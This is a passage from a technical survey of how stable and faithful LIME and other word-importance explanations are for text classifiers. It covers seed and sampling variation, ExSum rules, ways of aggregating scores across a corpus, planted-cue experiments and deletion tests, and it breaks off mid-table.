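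On real texts, agreement was higher for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion. The models were also more accurate on the abstracts (99.8%, compared with about 96%). Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, which is plausible. But the abstracts were also shorter, and because they were in English, they needed a different pretrained model. Any of these differences could have contributed.

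High accuracy doesn't guarantee stable explanations, as the class without "John" shows. Loncour's thesis also compared shortened news and opinion articles with French film reviews. Accuracy was about 91% for the articles and 87.5% for the reviews, but agreement was similar overall. For the reviews, it was around 0.5.

Explanations were less stable for opinion pieces than for news, although he had expected the reverse because opinion pieces contain more expressive words. One reason he suggests is that an opinion piece contains many strong markers, so different models can rely on different ones, as classifiers A and B do with "refugee" and "asylum". He also points out that two different explanations of the same prediction can both be faithful, each to its own model.

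### What carries over to LIME

LRP involves no random sampling, so the variation in both Belgian studies comes from training, and LIME would add sampling noise. However, LRP also uses a network's internal weights, while LIME uses only its outputs. If two networks had different weights but identical outputs for every possible text, their LRP explanations could differ, but LIME's coefficients for both would approach the same values as the number of samples grew. The LRP figures could therefore overstate or understate the variation a LIME user would see.

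Zafar and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, which, like LIME, fits a weighted linear model to texts with randomly hidden words. They compared pairs of transformers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers added for classification, across four datasets and four pretrained models. The Jaccard index between the two models' top 25% of tokens averaged 65%. For a 20-token sentence, this is roughly equivalent to sharing four of the top five tokens.

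To see how much of this agreement depended on training, they also compared a trained model with a copy whose output layers had random weights. The overlap fell to 29% for KernelSHAP, so most of its agreement depended on what the models had learned. For integrated gradients, a method based on the output's sensitivity to each token, the overlap was 56% between two trained models and 50% with the randomised copy. The copy kept the rest of the trained network, which may explain some of the 50% overlap, but the overlap between two trained models was still only slightly higher.

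In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) tested LIME on convolutional networks, an older type of neural text classifier, trained with ten seeds each. On average across the study, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Much of the study concerned attention weights, but LIME showed a similar pattern for the top 20% of words in news articles and film-review sentences.

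These results reflect both retraining and the sampling noise that Burger and colleagues measured, and that noise could account for much of the difference. To separate the two, a researcher could explain each retrained classifier several times and check whether explanations of different classifiers agree less than repeated explanations of the same one.

Some of the variation probably reflects differences between the models. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) trained five models of each type with different seeds and tested whether explanations differed more between models whose internal activations differed more. LIME did well in some settings, but no method was best in all of them. The comparison also included untrained models, so a good score may partly reflect the large difference between trained and untrained models rather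 than the smaller differences between seeds.

Scoring larger units of text can also make explanations more stable. If "refugee" and "asylum" occur in the same sentence, classifiers A, B and C will all give that sentence a high score. *More Than Words* (2021) found that sentence explanations usually agreed more between retrained models than word explanations did. In one comparison, the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of texts. The pattern reversed on one dataset, and chance matches are more likely when there are few units. In a text of four sentences, two random choices of the top sentence agree a quarter of the time.

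### Changing the training texts

All of these studies kept the training texts fixed and changed only the random elements of training. Training on a different sample of texts can also change an explanation, because words are distributed differently in each sample.

Suppose a word occurs in ten speeches, six of them from the left. If the true rate is also 60%, another ten speeches containing the word would come mostly from the right about 17% of the time and split evenly about 20% of the time. A classifier that relied only on this word could therefore switch from predicting left to predicting right when trained on a new sample. Retraining on the original ten speeches would never show this possibility, whatever the seed.

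Researchers can imitate new samples with the bootstrap, which draws documents at random from the corpus, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the documents. Suppose only one speech contains "asylum" without "refugee", and it is the only evidence of how the two words differ. About 37% of bootstrap samples won't include that speech. If there were three such speeches, about 5% of samples would miss all of them.

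Cross-validation is a weaker test. It divides the corpus into parts, called folds, and trains a classifier on all but one, leaving out a different fold each time. Any two training sets share 89% of their documents with ten folds and 75% with five, so similar explanations are unsurprising.

It also matters whether the researcher resamples speeches or speakers. In the Slovenian corpus, members of parliament gave about 19 speeches each on average. A bootstrap of speeches will almost never leave out a member who gave 19, so that person's verbal habits will influence nearly every classifier. A bootstrap of members, which keeps each member's speeches together, leaves out about 37% of the members each time. If a word on the list depends on a few talkative members, resampling members is much more likely to reveal it.

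If a classifier trained on speeches from 2015 associates "refugee" with the left and one trained on speeches from 2019 associates it with the right, the difference may reflect a change in political language. But the researcher first has to rule out ordinary sampling variation, for example by comparing this difference with those between classifiers trained on random samples of the same size from a single year.

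Retraining a transformer once on new texts also changes the order of the data, which mixes variation from the seed with variation from the training sample. Training with five seeds on each of five samples would separate them. In the Belgian study, fine-tuning took about eight minutes per model on one graphics card, so 25 models would take a little over three hours.

When Apley retrained a neural network on new numerical data in tables, correlated features made many of the PD curves badly wrong. By analogy, words that nearly always occur together could cause the same problem in text, but we can't tell from his result how large it would be.

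### One explanation for many classifiers

Madhyastha and Jain ask whether an explanation describes one trained model or a class of models. If it describes one model, an average of explanations across seeds might seem to describe a classifier that doesn't exist.

Suppose half of the seeds produce classifier A and the other half produce B. The average explanation gives "refugee" and "asylum" equal weight. This is wrong for A, because deleting "asylum" has no effect on A's output. However, the average describes the corpus better than either explanation alone, because the two words are equally good evidence there. A researcher studying the speakers should therefore prefer the average, while anyone who has to account for A's decisions should explain A.

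With LIME, however, the average explanation is also the explanation of a classifier that a researcher can use, the ensemble that averages the models' probabilities. The same is true of PD curves. The objection no longer applies if the researcher also makes predictions with the ensemble.

Even so, five copies of A and five of B have the same average as ten copies of C. Reporting the share of models that rank each word near the top would distinguish the two cases.

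Bogaert and colleagues did something similar to find new features for their logistic regression. They trained ten CamemBERT models, explained each model's predictions on all 1,000 test articles, and kept the words that ranked among the 100 highest on average for at least five models. The news list included "Thursday", "according to" and the name of the news agency AFP. The opinion list included "in short", "imagine" and "disaster". They used these patterns to derive nine features, such as the frequency of verbs of thinking and of quotation.

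Adding the features significantly raised the logistic regression's accuracy on *Le Soir*, from 76.8% to 80.6%. The words came from RTBF articles, so the pooled explanations had captured something that also held for another outlet. The gain isn't clear evidence for averaging, though, because they didn't try the same procedure with a single model's list. The lists also contained "parking" and "Flemish", which they suspected were quirks of the corpus. Such words, like "Posting" in the newsgroup example, can remain however many seeds are averaged.

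Another approach is to make training itself less variable. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used a special training procedure to raise the overlap between four models' top tokens from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56. Madhyastha and Jain averaged each network's weights over the course of training and replaced the weights with the averages after every pass through the data. This reduced the variation in accuracy between seeds by 72% on average, and the LIME explanations became more alike. The method produces a single network rather than an ensemble.

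But making training more consistent adds no evidence for choosing one synonym over the other. If a procedure produced classifier A every time, the explanations would agree perfectly, but they still wouldn't support the claim that the left talks about refugees rather than asylum. Researchers could detect this problem before training by counting how many speeches contain one word without the other.

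## From a few explained documents to a statement about the classifier

Suppose a researcher uses LIME to explain one classifier's outputs for a dozen speeches. "Refugee" pushes the output to the left in most of them, and the researcher concludes that the classifier treats the word as left-wing. That conclusion also covers thousands of speeches for which the researcher has no explanations.

LIME's procedure doesn't justify generalizing from a few explained speeches to the classifier, because it tests only copies of each explained speech with words deleted, and no other speech in the corpus is such a copy. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved a related limit for outsiders who see only a sample of cases with their predictions and explanations. These outsiders can check an explanation only against other cases in the region it describes, so if the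 regions are small, they need an enormous sample. Researchers who can run the classifier can instead explain more documents and count how often a pattern holds.

### A rule drawn from one review

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, built a framework for this kind of counting. Their first example was a RoBERTa classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 95.6% accuracy. They explained it with SHAP, which scores a word by the average change in the output when the word is added to different subsets of the text's other words. They rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1.

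In one positive review, "memorable" had the highest score, 0.48, and "for" had −0.02. A reader might infer that the classifier gives high scores to very positive words and ignores stop words (common words such as "for" and "the"). ExSum turns such an inference into a rule that specifies which words it applies to and what range their scores should fall in. Here, the rule would be that every word more positive than "memorable", according to the dataset's own sentiment ratings, scores at least 0.48. Three measures describe the quality of a rule:

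- Coverage is the share of words in the corpus to which the rule applies, with each document counting equally.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the probability that the score of a word drawn at random from the whole corpus falls in that range.

The "memorable" rule had a coverage of 1.6%, a sharpness of 99.8% and a validity of only 3.1%. To reach 90% validity, Zhou and his co-authors had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1. Sharpness then fell to 28.6%, so 71.4% of all words would have satisfied the rule.

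The reader's inference was partly right. Very positive words scored above 0.48 about fifteen times as often as words in general (3.1% against 0.2%), so the classifier does respond to them. But the score of 0.48 for "memorable" was a poor guide to how strongly it responds to such words. "Memorable" stood out because it had the highest score in its sentence, and a score chosen for being high will usually exceed the scores of similar words elsewhere. The same applies to any LIME coefficient that a researcher quotes because it is striking.

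The inference about stop words was also inaccurate. Only 64% of stop words scored within 0.05 of zero, although the example of "for" had not suggested this.

### Reading ten explanations

Zhou and colleagues also simulated readers who look at 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences before drawing conclusions. Some started with a belief, such as that stop words score near zero, and adjusted it to fit the examples. Others took the middle 90% of the scores they had seen as the range for a group of words, or gave every word its own range. The table shows how the resulting rules performed on 1,910 other sentences after the reader had seen ten random ones. The last column is 1 minus sharpness, which is the validity expected for words drawn at random.

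| How the reader set the range | Words covered | Validity | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjusted to examples | positive words | 71% | 48% |
| Belief adjusted to examples | stop words | 56% | 44% |
| Middle 90% of scores seen | positive words | 75% | 68% |
| Middle 90% of scores seen | stop words | 84% | 75% |
| Separate range for each word | every word seen | 68% | 52% |

Only one rule passed 80%, and three quarters of all words would have satisfied it anyway.

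Part of the shortfall is sampling error. The middle 90% of 20 independent scores contains, on average, about 81% of new scores, compared with about 88% for 100 scores. Reading more explanations therefore helped the readers who relied on the scores they had seen. With 30 sentences, their rules reached 82% for positive words and 86% for stop words.

Seeing 30 sentences instead of ten did not help the readers who started with a belief. Their validity for stop words stayed almost the same, at 57%, because they kept averaging the evidence with a wrong assumption. A researcher who expects "refugee" to be a left-wing word could make the same mistake.

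### Nine rules for a whole classifier

Zhou and his co-authors then tried to summarise the sentiment classifier with nine rules that together covered every word. They spent about three hours writing the rules from 300 explained sentences, aiming for 90% validity. On 1,910 held-out sentences, the rules achieved 89.4% validity and 26.2% sharpness.

The rules had a validity of 90.7% on the original 300 sentences and held up well on new ones. But they were so vague that a randomly chosen score would have satisfied them about 74% of the time, and Zhou and his co-authors call the understanding they gained crude. The test sentences also came from the same dataset as the original ones, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of text.

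Some of the nine rules were much more informative than others. Strongly negative adjectives scored below −0.06 about 92% of the time, with a sharpness of 83.5%. The range for weakly positive words had to extend down to −0.11 because the classifier's explanations often gave these words negative scores.

The range of scores for stop words was −0.07 to 0.12 on average. Zhou and his co-authors attribute the tilt towards positive scores to grammar. SHAP hides words to compute its scores, and hiding stop words makes a sentence ungrammatical, which the classifier tends to rate as more negative. If so, the scores accurately reflect how the classifier treats ungrammatical sentences, but that treatment matters little for its predictions on ordinary reviews.

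For a second task, they used LIME to explain a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They wrote eleven rules from 500 examples and tested them on about 40,000 others, where validity was 90.0% and sharpness 29.1%. They compared these rules with an automatic summary that gave each word a range around its average LIME score. At about the same sharpness, this summary needed more than 2,000 ranges, covered only 82% of the words in the new examples, and was valid for 84% of those. For this classifier, a few rules about context were a better summary than a list of average scores per word.

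### When a vague rule is correct

Correct explanations can produce a wide range of scores. If a decision tree first checks whether a value is above 3, it sends 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, and correct explanations of these two cases may have nothing in common. In the "not good film" classifier, the effect of "good" likewise changes sign when "not" is present. Any single rule about "good" must allow for both effects, but two rules, one for each context, could be exact.

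Context should also matter to the question classifier, because a word's importance should depend on whether the other question contains it too. Zhou and his co-authors therefore wrote rules that compared the scores of matching words. When the classifier decided that the questions differed, a word's score was usually within 0.07 of its match's score. When it decided that they meant the same, the margin had to be widened to 0.18. They suggest that a verdict of "same meaning" requires every part of both questions to fit, so each word's contribution depends on the structure of the sentences.

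This is plausible, but sampling noise could produce a similar pattern. LIME's coefficients are noisier when the linear model fits poorly, which is likely when it has to fit every part of the text. Running LIME twice on the same texts would show how much of the spread is noise. Deleting the word from each text would show whether the classifier's output changes by similarly varied amounts. If it does, the classifier depends on context, and a narrower rule would be wrong.

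ExSum alone can't settle this, because validity compares a rule with the explanations, not with the classifier. If a method gave every word a score of zero, the rule "every word scores zero" would have perfect coverage and validity, but we would learn nothing about the classifier from it. Its sharpness would also be perfect, because the exact formula leaves a word's own score out of the range.

### Choosing which explanations to read

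If a reader has time for only a few explanations, it matters which ones they see. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a selection method called SP-LIME together with LIME itself. It explains every document in the corpus and then gives each word j an importance

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's LIME coefficient in document i. The value of a set of documents is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME picks documents one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most value. If the reader has already seen an explanation with "refugee" and "border", another with the same two words adds nothing, while one with "pension" does. This procedure always achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the value of the best possible set.

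Ribeiro and his co-authors tested SP-LIME on people without expertise in machine learning, who had to choose between two classifiers of newsgroup posts. One classifier had learned from the original posts, and the other from a version with many misleading words removed. Each person saw explanations of six posts, and each explanation showed six words. People identified the better classifier more often when SP-LIME had picked the posts than when the posts were picked at random. In another experiment, people marked words that a classifier shouldn't use. They removed 200 words on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection, and the retrained classifiers were more accurate on religious websites.

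SP-LIME is less suitable for estimating how often a pattern holds, because it is designed to pick an unusual sample. When the simulated readers in the ExSum study based their range for stop words on ten sentences chosen this way, validity was 72%, compared with 84% for ten random sentences. Zhou and his co-authors found generally lower validity with SP-LIME and attributed this to its under-representation of common words. A researcher could use SP-LIME to look for suspicious words such as "Posting", and then draw a random sample to find out how much they matter. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) also reduces many local explanations to a small set, so the same caution applies if that set is not a random sample.

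### Adding up scores over a corpus

Instead of reading explanations one at a time, researchers can combine them into one ranking of words, as Saynova and colleagues did with LIME scores for Swedish speeches. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova argue for combining scores in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022), because reading many examples is tedious and isolated examples don't reveal general patterns.

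The ranking of words depends heavily on the formula. One formula adds up the absolute values of a word's coefficients over all documents. SP-LIME's importance is the square root of this sum, so it gives the same ranking. Another formula divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero coefficient. The table shows four words in an invented corpus of 1,000 speeches.

| Word | Speeches with the word | Average absolute coefficient | Total | Rank by total | Rank by average |
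|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 900 | 0.01 | 9.0 | 1 | 4 |
| border | 150 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 2 | 3 |
| deportation | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| lighthouse | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |

The two formulas rank the words in exactly opposite orders. Both orders are valid. The total shows which words have the largest combined effect across the corpus, and the average shows which have the largest effect where they occur. A researcher who reports only "the most important words" hasn't said which of these is meant.

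Summing absolute values also makes noise look like importance, because positive and negative errors can't cancel. The earlier estimate of LIME's sampling noise used a typical gap of 0.1 between the classifier's output and the linear model's. With that gap and 500 altered versions per speech, a word that the classifier ignores would have an average absolute coefficient of about 0.009. Over 900 speeches, that adds up to about 7.9, more than the total for "border". With 5,000 versions per speech, the total would be about 2.5.

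This calculation assumes that LIME returns a coefficient for every word. By default it returns only ten, and a program that combines the lists will usually treat the missing words as zeros. That removes much of the noise from the totals but distorts the averages. If "border" is in the top ten for only five of the 150 speeches that contain it, the formula averages over those five and leaves out the 145 in which the word hardly mattered.

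Absolute values also hide direction. A word that pushes half the speeches to the left and half to the right can top either ranking, even if its signed average is zero. Reporting both the absolute and signed averages would reveal such words. The signed average is closer to what a PD curve shows, and it also depends on which documents the researcher includes.

Other formulas can rank words differently. *NormLime* (2019) averages a word's absolute coefficients, giving more weight to explanations in which the word is relatively important. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) ranked the features of an income classifier by several summaries of their SHAP scores. Capital loss came eighth by average absolute score but second by range (highest score minus lowest) because of a few extreme cases. Evkoski and Pollak ranked Slovenian words by their most extreme score, so a single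 speech can also change a word's rank.

All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues first interviewed relied on feature rankings by average absolute score. Seven of them later saw four different feature rankings for the same model and became less certain about what it had learned. Their reduced certainty seems like an improvement, given how much the rankings differed.

### Which formula describes the classifier best?

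Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared formulas by using each to rank all words, removing the highest-ranked words from every test document, and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. A good ranking should produce a large fall after a few deletions.

The tests used LIME scores for neural classifiers of review sentences and newsgroup posts. SP-LIME's formula did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few deletions. The average per document did much better. On the newsgroup posts, which had 20 possible labels, the best formula reduced a word's total if its importance was spread over many labels.

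Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found nearly the reverse. The plain average did worst, and SP-LIME's formula did about as well as their own new one. They used a different explanation method, Anchor, which marks a word if the classifier usually keeps its label when that word stays and a language model replaces other words. Their deletion test also differed, and that difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

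Van der Linden and her co-authors deleted the same number of words from every document, starting with its highest-ranked words. Under SP-LIME's formula, those would often be words like "the". Mor and his co-authors deleted only the 20 highest-ranked words in the whole corpus and left documents without any of them unchanged. Deleting a rare word then has almost no overall effect, however strong the word is, so this test favours formulas that rank frequent words highly, whereas the first favours those that rank strong words highly.

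The lists show both weaknesses. For classifiers of spam reviews on Amazon, the average produced words such as "mouths", "files" and "wars", while SP-LIME's formula included "it", "the" and "my". Mor and colleagues designed their formula to favour words that Anchor marks often and rarely leaves unmarked. The formula's list for genuine toy reviews included "broke", "waste" and "small". A simpler remedy is to exclude stop words and any word that occurs in too few documents.

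They also checked some of the words directly. When they added "It is just a small item." to spam reviews of toys, the classifier's accuracy fell by 60%. With "usual" in place of "small", it fell by only 8%. They wrote these sentences by hand for a few selected words, so the results don't validate the whole list. But the results are better evidence about "small" than its rank is, because they show the classifier responding to the word in many different reviews.

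A single ranking for the whole corpus still doesn't account for context. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier that detects chatbots posing as customers. It ranks words separately for each thing a customer might be doing, such as stating a preferred area for a hotel. In every comparison, these rankings predicted the effect of deleting words better than one ranking for all messages. This supports the view that a word's importance depends on context, but the separate rankings may also have done better because more of their words occurred in the test messages.

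### The cost of explaining everything

These formulas and SP-LIME all require an explanation of every document they cover. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that this can take a lot of computation. For the 2,974 Slovenian speeches, LIME's default settings would require almost 15 million passes through the classifier. This would take about two and a half hours with the random forest, which needs three seconds per explanation, but a transformer could take far longer.

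Mor and his co-authors needed almost two days to run the published Anchor code on 10,000 documents. They cut this to just over an hour by improving the code, and to minutes by accepting less precise scores for individual documents. The faster versions generally found about 80% of the same top 20 words. The documents had at most 200 characters, however, and the running time grew in proportion to the length limit.

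A random sample of documents is often enough. For signed averages, explaining many speeches roughly is also better than explaining a few precisely. For a fixed total number of passes, LIME's sampling noise adds the same amount to the error of the average however the passes are divided among speeches, but the error from differences between speeches shrinks as the number of speeches grows. Explaining 1,000 speeches with 1,000 versions each therefore gives a more accurate average than explaining 200 with 5,000 each, as long as the number of versions stays well above the number of distinct words in a speech.

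## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

To check LIME's scores, researchers need a classifier whose predictions they can already explain. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations included over 90% of the words that a prediction depended on. Removing words one at a time worked much worse on the trees because removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged, as in the "food" example.

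This is good evidence for small bag-of-words models, although it tests only whether LIME lists the right words, not whether it gives them the right coefficients. Researchers can't limit a fine-tuned transformer to ten words in this way, so they plant a known answer in its training data instead.

### Planting a word that decides the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts into which they had inserted invented tokens. The tokens alone decided the label of each copy, under one of three rules:

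- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone predicted nothing.

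They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in sequence. On new texts with planted tokens, both were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. BERT and the LSTM must therefore have been using the planted tokens.

Each explanation method was then scored by its precision, the share of the planted tokens it ranked first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair). The table averages the results over the three datasets. LIME used 3,000 altered versions of each text and either deleted words or replaced them with the classifier's token for unknown words. The gradient method measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's numerical representation.

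| Classifier | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME, deletion | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BERT | LIME, replacement | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | LIME, deletion | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | LIME, replacement | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | Gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

LIME almost always finds a single decisive word, given enough versions of the text. When explaining BERT on the toxicity comments with versions made by deleting words, it found the decisive word in 59% of comments with 100 versions and 94% with 3,000.

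Pairs of tokens are harder for LIME to find. Finding one of the two every time gives a precision of 0.5, so if LIME always found at least one, a precision of 0.67 means that it found both in only a third of the texts. For BERT and the token-in-context rule on the toxicity comments, a reader would have had to go through an average of 78 words of LIME's ranking to see both tokens. Someone who read only the top ten could easily conclude that one token decides the label by itself, even though the training data was designed so that it doesn't.

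The gradient method was nearly perfect for BERT and poor for the LSTM, so a method's success with one kind of classifier is weak evidence that it will work with another.

### How well is the answer known?

In roughly half of the planted texts, the original words already support the planted label, so deleting the planted tokens might change nothing. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the planted tokens contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

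The results for pairs are harder to interpret. If a classifier needed both tokens equally, LIME would give them equal coefficients, because swapping their roles would change nothing. A large gap between their ranks suggests that the classifier treats them differently once LIME has removed other words. High accuracy on complete texts shows that the pair decides the label in those texts, but not how the classifier responds when words are missing. Some of LIME's apparent mistakes may therefore accurately describe unusual behaviour on these altered texts.

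*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of a set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. LIME usually fails the second condition, since few people fine-tune BERT on texts with half their words missing. The planted-token results fit this view. Replacing words with BERT's unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with its mask token, and Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning had included only the unknown-word token.

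The experiment tests whether LIME finds a token that the classifier uses, but not whether LIME would also highlight that token for a classifier that ignores it. The researchers could have tested for such false alarms by inserting the tokens into texts and running LIME on the classifiers trained on the original data. They also ran each setting once, with one trained model, so the results don't show variation between seeds.

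### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews, which is more realistic than planting invented tokens that always determine the label. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer a prompt asking whether a review was positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones.

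The names were in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. Replacing the original actor with the "bad" one lowered accuracy on positive test reviews from 84% to 54%, and using the "good" one in negative reviews lowered accuracy on those from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review in which the name was associated with the opposite label. A much weaker cue, with each name in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those having the expected label, still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

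In a corpus the size of the Slovenian one, 0.3% would be nine speeches. The absolute number probably matters as well as the percentage, but a classifier could plausibly learn a cue from so few texts that nobody reading a sample would notice it.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. They ran the model on reviews with a neutral name, but replaced the internal signals in a few components with those the "bad" name had produced. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. They used these components to build a new explanation method. Unlike LIME, it requires access to the model's internals.

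Swapping a name in every review and comparing the results essentially computes a PD curve with a few values. ICE and PD curves therefore give the right answer here almost by definition, as long as the researcher already suspects that the name affects the prediction.

No one seems to have run planted-answer tests of LIME on the large prompted models that many researchers now use. A researcher could do so without any training, by instructing the model in the prompt to label every speech containing a certain word as left-wing, confirming that its labels follow the instruction, and then checking whether LIME ranks that word first. An instruction may work differently from a pattern learned in training, but a method that failed this test would be hard to trust on the same model. For language-model classifiers, *PLEX* (2025) instead trains a second network to predict word-importance scores from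 the model's internal representations. This avoids altering the text for each new explanation, but the scores used for training would need the same kind of check.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who, unlike an experimenter who has planted a token, don't know what to look for. They worked with images and did not test LIME, so their results apply to text only by analogy.

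The researchers added a visual cue (a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if it predicted that class more than 85% of the time when the cue was added to other images, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it. In the dog-breed task, their explanations scored 0.71 to 0.88 for similarity to an ideal explanation that marked only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. But for a normal classifier, which ignored the tag, they still scored 0.73 to 0.81. Highlighting the tag was therefore almost no evidence that the classifier used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it. The blur's counterpart in text would be a cue that isn't a word,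 such as a speech's length.

In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, some after a warning about possible misleading cues. Without the warning, the median rating for classifiers that relied on such a cue was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for one method, which tests for concepts that the user names in advance, and stayed at 3 for the other two.

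Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a much better result with LIME, using a classifier they deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. But the researchers asked the students directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and had no comparison group that answered twice without explanations. The follow-up *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some methods may detect unsuspected cues.

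A political scientist is usually in a position more like that of the participants who were not warned. "Posting" is easy to recognize as out of place in a list of words about atheism, but a misleading cue such as the name of a talkative member's home town can look like a finding about regional politics.

### Deleting the top words

Researchers don't know the right explanation for most classifiers, so they often test an explanation by deleting its highest-ranked words and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. One objection is that this test favours methods that are also based on deletion.

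Pham and colleagues demonstrated this with two ways of scoring words in film-review sentences. One deletes each word in turn, and the other averages over BERT's suggested replacements for it. The researchers removed up to 20% of each text's words, starting with the highest-ranked, and summarised the probabilities during removal in one number, where lower is better.

| How the test removes words | Scores from deletion | Scores from BERT's replacements |
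|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |

Each method ranked first on the test that resembled it. The same reversal between tests occurred, with larger gaps, when the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. An earlier study used only the test with BERT's replacements and concluded that scoring by replacement was better.

Despite this bias, a deletion test is the right way to check a claim about deletion, such as the claim that deleting "refugee" would lower the probability of "left". The bias becomes a problem when someone uses the result to argue that one method is more faithful in general. LIME's scores also come from deleting words, so a good result on a deletion test is weaker evidence of LIME's faithfulness than it appears.

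### Retraining without the top words

A deletion test may also measure how much damaged texts confuse the classifier. Retraining on such texts avoids this problem. Pham and colleagues retrained classifiers to compare LIME with and without infilling, and also tested other methods and smaller deletions. The table shows the average accuracy of five new BERT classifiers per setting, where lower is better. Accuracy on the full texts was 92.6%.

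| Share of words deleted | LIME | LIME with BERT infilling | One word at a time | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 67.9% | 85.6% |

Every method found far more informative words than random selection did. Infilling improved LIME at each level, but scoring words by deleting them one at a time did better than either version of LIME at 20% and 30%. The advantage of infilling depends on how the test handles removed words. When BERT and not a gap replaced them, the two versions of LIME were nearly tied at 30%, with 70.6% for the ordinary version and 70.5% for the infilled one.

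Oddly, LIME's accuracy column shows that the new classifiers did better with 30% of the words missing than with 20%. This may be because the deletions themselves reveal the label. LIME picks words that support the predicted label, so a negative review loses its negative words first. A new classifier could learn that a text with only praise left was probably negative.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new classifier can use different words from the old one. If the original relied on "refugee" and ignored "asylum", which always appears alongside it, a faithful explanation ranks "refugee" first. But if "refugee" is deleted from every speech, the new classifier will use "asylum" and be just as accurate, so the explanation will fail the test. Bastings and colleagues mention a variant that removes words in several rounds and retrains after each, which would remove "asylum"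 in the second round. Even then, the test measures how much information the words carry about the labels, which may interest someone studying the speakers, but not whether the explanation is faithful to the original classifier.

### When methods disagree

Another common check is to apply several explanation methods to the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

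They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on an LSTM that sorted news texts by topic. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. They used enough samples for the explanations to settle, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

They also report that most pairs of methods agreed on less than 10% of the top 11 words, but this figure counts a word only if both methods rank it in exactly the same position. One extra word at the top of one list can therefore reduce the figure to zero. The rank correlations are a fairer summary and still show substantial disagreement.

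"Not good film" shows how methods can disagree without any of them miscalculating. The table gives each word's score for the probability of "positive".

| Word | Effect in the full review | SHAP | LIME, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| good | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| film | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

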